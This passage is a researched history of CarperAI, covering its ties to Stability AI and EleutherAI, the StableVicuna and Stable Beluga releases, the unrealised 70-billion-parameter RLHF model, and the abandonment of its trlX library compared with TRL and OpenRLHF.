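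None of these organisations explained who picked the projects, whether CarperAI was ever a legal entity or what its staff had agreed to. A biography in Castricato's talk abstract from December 2023 describes him as the former head of large language models at Stability AI and former team lead at CarperAI. If he held both posts at once, he may have had considerable influence over the lab's work, but the biography gives no dates and does not name his superiors. Journalists also described CarperAI's role differently in July 2023, when VentureBeat called it a subsidiary that had released Stability AI's new models and The Decoder wrote that Stability AI had released them "together with CarperAI". EleutherAI still lists trlX among the releases on its website and credits the CarperAI team.

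### StableVicuna, April 2023

StableVicuna was a chatbot with 13 billion parameters, based on Vicuna, which another team had made by training Meta's LLaMA further on instructions. CarperAI trained Vicuna on more example conversations, built a reward model and then ran PPO with trlX. The human preference data all came from other groups. Stability AI lists 7,213 samples from the OpenAssistant project, 160,800 labels from Anthropic and 348,718 preferences from a Stanford collection.

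Stability AI thanked Duy Phung for training the model. It then thanked its "open-source contributors": Philwee for help with evaluation, the OpenAssistant team for early access to data, "Jonathan from CarperAI" for work on the demo, and two people at Hugging Face for helping set it up. Jonathan is presumably Jonathan Tow. The trlX paper lists both Tow and Phung under Stability AI as well as CarperAI, so "open-source contributor" could evidently mean a paid employee. Philwee is the only person on the list who looks like a possible volunteer, and Stability AI does not give Philwee's employer.

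On the download page for *StableVicuna-13B*, CarperAI invited questions on its own Discord server and on Stability AI's. Outsiders could therefore discuss the finished model with the people who made it. It is unknown whether they could also watch the training or suggest changes.

Researchers who wanted to repeat the work had less material than the phrase "open source" in Stability AI's headline suggests. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna*, last updated in September 2025, CarperAI published neither the training code nor a paper or preprint. Its documentation was minimal, and Meta had never disclosed what text it used to train LLaMA. The model did not work as downloaded, because CarperAI supplied only the differences between its parameters and LLaMA's. Users had to apply to Meta for the original parameters and run a script to combine the two. The licence also banned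 commercial use, which open-source licences must allow under the usual definition.

The index's judgment of the code is a little harsh, since trlX was public and CarperAI's page links to the PPO program and gives the main settings. A skilled reader could have attempted a close replication. In describing the data, CarperAI attributes one set of 400,000 examples to GPT-4, but Stability AI attributes it to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Stability AI is almost certainly right, because CarperAI's own citation for the dataset has GPT-3.5-Turbo in its title.

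### FreeWilly, July 2023

Stability AI released two much larger models, FreeWilly1 and FreeWilly2, on 21 July 2023 and renamed them Stable Beluga within about a week. The first used Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA and the second its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The original name was a joke about Orca, a Microsoft project in which a small model learns from a large model's written-out reasoning. The FreeWilly team made 600,000 examples of this kind, about a tenth as many as Microsoft had used, and trained Meta's models to imitate them. Stability AI does not mention any reinforcement learning, the technique Castricato had founded CarperAI to spread, so the largest models to carry the lab's name apparently did not use it.

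It is hard to find out who built the Stable Beluga models. Stability AI names only Enrico Shippole, who created the four datasets from which the team took its instructions, and otherwise thanks a "passionate team of researchers, engineers, and collaborators". The change history of the second model's download page, Stability AI's *StableBeluga2* (2023), is the closest thing to a list of builders. The users dmayhem93 and ncoop57 prepared files there on the day of the release, and GageWeike edited the description two days later, but people who upload a model did not necessarily train it. None of the three is among the five core developers of trlX. The files are also in Stability AI's account, whereas StableVicuna's are in CarperAI's.

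Public involvement seems to have begun at the release. Stability AI had tested the models internally for harmful answers, and then asked the community to help test them further. Hugging Face reproduced the benchmark scores on the day of the release, and by 27 July the models were first and fourth on its public leaderboard. Being able to download the models and check the results benefited outsiders, but Stability AI was following the "develop-then-release" approach that Linåker and colleagues describe, and EleutherAI had defined its own practice in contrast to that approach.

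Stable Beluga's terms were also stricter than StableVicuna's. Stability AI's *Stable Beluga Non-Commercial Community License Agreement* (2023) describes the models as the company's "proprietary" software and does not mention CarperAI. People could copy and modify the models, but not for commercial or production use. Stability AI could revoke this permission, and anyone who lost it for breaking the terms had to delete the models.

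### The announced model

In 2022, CarperAI and its partners promised to train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch. Neither release was that model, and it seems never to have appeared. It was not among the ten most recently updated of the 14 models on CarperAI's Hugging Face page in June 2026. The other four had not changed since December 2022, months before Shivanshu Purohit described such a model as a goal for later in 2023.

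StableVicuna was presented as the first open model of its kind trained with RLHF, which had been the main claim for the model announced earlier. But it was less than a fifth of the planned size, it was built on a model Meta had trained, and its makers used existing preference data instead of collecting new feedback as the partners had planned.

No partner is known to have announced a cancellation. EleutherAI, which was to help train the underlying model, explained why it had become less interested in training large models generally. It had started because researchers had no other way to get access to a model like GPT-3. By the end of 2022, EleutherAI writes, its GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth-largest public model, and the largest was as big as GPT-3, so its members felt free to study models instead of supplying them. The same reasoning could have applied to CarperAI's model, but EleutherAI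 does not mention that model.

### The end of work on trlX

Castricato left in the summer of 2023. He told Interconnects the following February that he had returned to EleutherAI because he missed being an engineer and liked writing code all day. He continued to work on RLHF there, on infrastructure, according to his December biography. By the time of the interview he had also founded a start-up, Synth Labs. He did not say in the interview why work on trlX stopped.

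CarperAI and Stability AI didn't either, as far as the public record shows. His departure is an obvious possible explanation, but other people could have carried on without him, and the last change to the repository came months later, on 8 January 2024. In its README, CarperAI cites the trlX paper from the December 2023 conference, so some of the final work may have been just a citation update.

Dependence on Stability AI is another possible explanation. In *Leaving Stability*, Scotti recalls that the company gave free computing to volunteers in several Discord communities, including CarperAI's, and that his own group's situation was "a bit too good to be true". He was explaining his own departure, however, so his account is not evidence about trlX.

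In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded 98 open issues, a GitHub count that includes unmerged pull requests. People were still trying to get help. A later update of the index, probably from autumn 2025, shows that six people had opened seven new issues and someone had submitted a pull request in the previous year. It shows no replies to any of them, and nobody had merged the pull request. As of June 2026, CarperAI still pointed would-be contributors to its guidelines, with no notice that maintenance had ended.

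The beginner's task from February 2023 was also still open and unassigned in July 2026, according to *Repository Issues*. Some of the listing's information was probably out of date, because it shows fewer stars for trlX than the repository had in March 2025. More importantly, glerzing had already worked on the task in 2023, so it may have been partly or even completely finished, with nobody left to close it.

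### What an open licence could preserve

trlX has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. CarperAI could not take this permission back from people who already had the code, and they did not need its help to continue. GitHub users had made about 480 forks, or copies, by March 2025, and 26 more appeared in the year that Ecosyste.ms recorded later. Many forks are private experiments or simple backups, so the number does not show that anyone took over the project. Researchers can still read the code, reuse parts of it and cite the paper.

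Some of the other products remain in use too. CarperAI's Hugging Face page shows about 940 recent downloads for StableVicuna and 1,370 for a small model that summarises text. But the public StableVicuna demo is paused, and two web applications from the code-collection project display errors. Unlike downloaded files, which can last for years without attention, a running service needs someone to pay for it and repair it.

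One of trlX's installation files requires exact 2022 versions of eight other packages, including Hugging Face's main library for language models. Anyone reviving the code has to recreate that old environment or update trlX to work with newer packages, which the licence permits.

### Two libraries that continued

TRL, which Castricato had found buggy and abandoned, outlasted trlX, the library he made from it. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports three million downloads a month, more than 75 training methods and hundreds of contributors. It compares TRL with eight other libraries, but not with trlX.

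The difference matters because the methods changed, and somebody had to add each new one to a library and keep it working. trlX offers PPO and ILQL. In late 2023 many developers moved to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Castricato said DPO got most of the way to PPO's results with a small fraction of the computing, which made it practical for people with a single consumer graphics card. Later methods replaced human preferences with automatic checks, for example of whether a mathematical answer is correct.

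Hugging Face divides TRL into stable and experimental parts. New methods go into the experimental part, where the developers can change them without warning. They move a method to the stable part if enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. They have continued to do so since version 1.0. For example, Hugging Face's *TRL* announces that a tool for training one model to imitate another has become stable.

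OpenRLHF is closer to trlX in purpose, since its developers also designed it for PPO on models of 70 billion parameters or more. They published it in August 2023, around the time Castricato left CarperAI, and were still announcing new features in September 2026. Yet in November 2026 Enterprise DNA, a software directory, counted 317 open issues for OpenRLHF, over three times as many as for trlX, and gave about 50 days as the time to a first reply. A long list of open issues is therefore poor evidence that a project has been neglected. The clearer sign for trlX is that nobody has changed its code since January 2024.

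### EleutherAI's institute with open doors

After a lull in 2022, EleutherAI instead announced a non-profit institute in March 2023. It said that over twenty regular contributors were working full-time on research, but did not say that the institute employed them all. Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Purohit were to run the institute on donations and grants. EleutherAI promised to keep its Discord server open and compared itself to a research institute where anyone could walk in, listen to meetings and join the conversation.

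EleutherAI says it still works this way. In December 2026, it had 15 full- and part-time staff and "a dozen or so" regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It coordinates projects mainly on the public server, which it says "does not strongly differentiate" between these groups. This claim about how people treat each other is difficult to check from outside. Staff are paid, however, and presumably have more time to work on the projects.

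EleutherAI asks newcomers who want to learn about AI research to mostly observe its server, because the server is for discussion among researchers. It runs a separate programme for beginners, the Summer of Open AI Research, online for five weeks every year. Experienced researchers from the staff and the wider community mentor people there who have done little research. CarperAI labelled some tasks for beginners but is not known to have run a comparable programme.

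EleutherAI also helps other groups with grants, processors and administration, and says it has distributed more than $1 million to community projects. It does not want to absorb every promising group and hopes these groups will set their own agendas. It reports over 200 active members a month and more than 150 community researchers, compared with about a dozen regular volunteers.

EleutherAI and CarperAI differed in too many other ways to attribute EleutherAI's survival to its open server and non-profit status. EleutherAI was two years older, worked on many subjects and could drop a project without losing its purpose. It also raised money from several sources and kept Biderman as a leader. CarperAI concentrated on RLHF and on one demanding library, relied heavily on one company and lost its founder within about a year and a half. The two histories are also linked. Stability AI's support helped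 to revive EleutherAI in 2022, and EleutherAI later gave Castricato somewhere to continue his work on RLHF.
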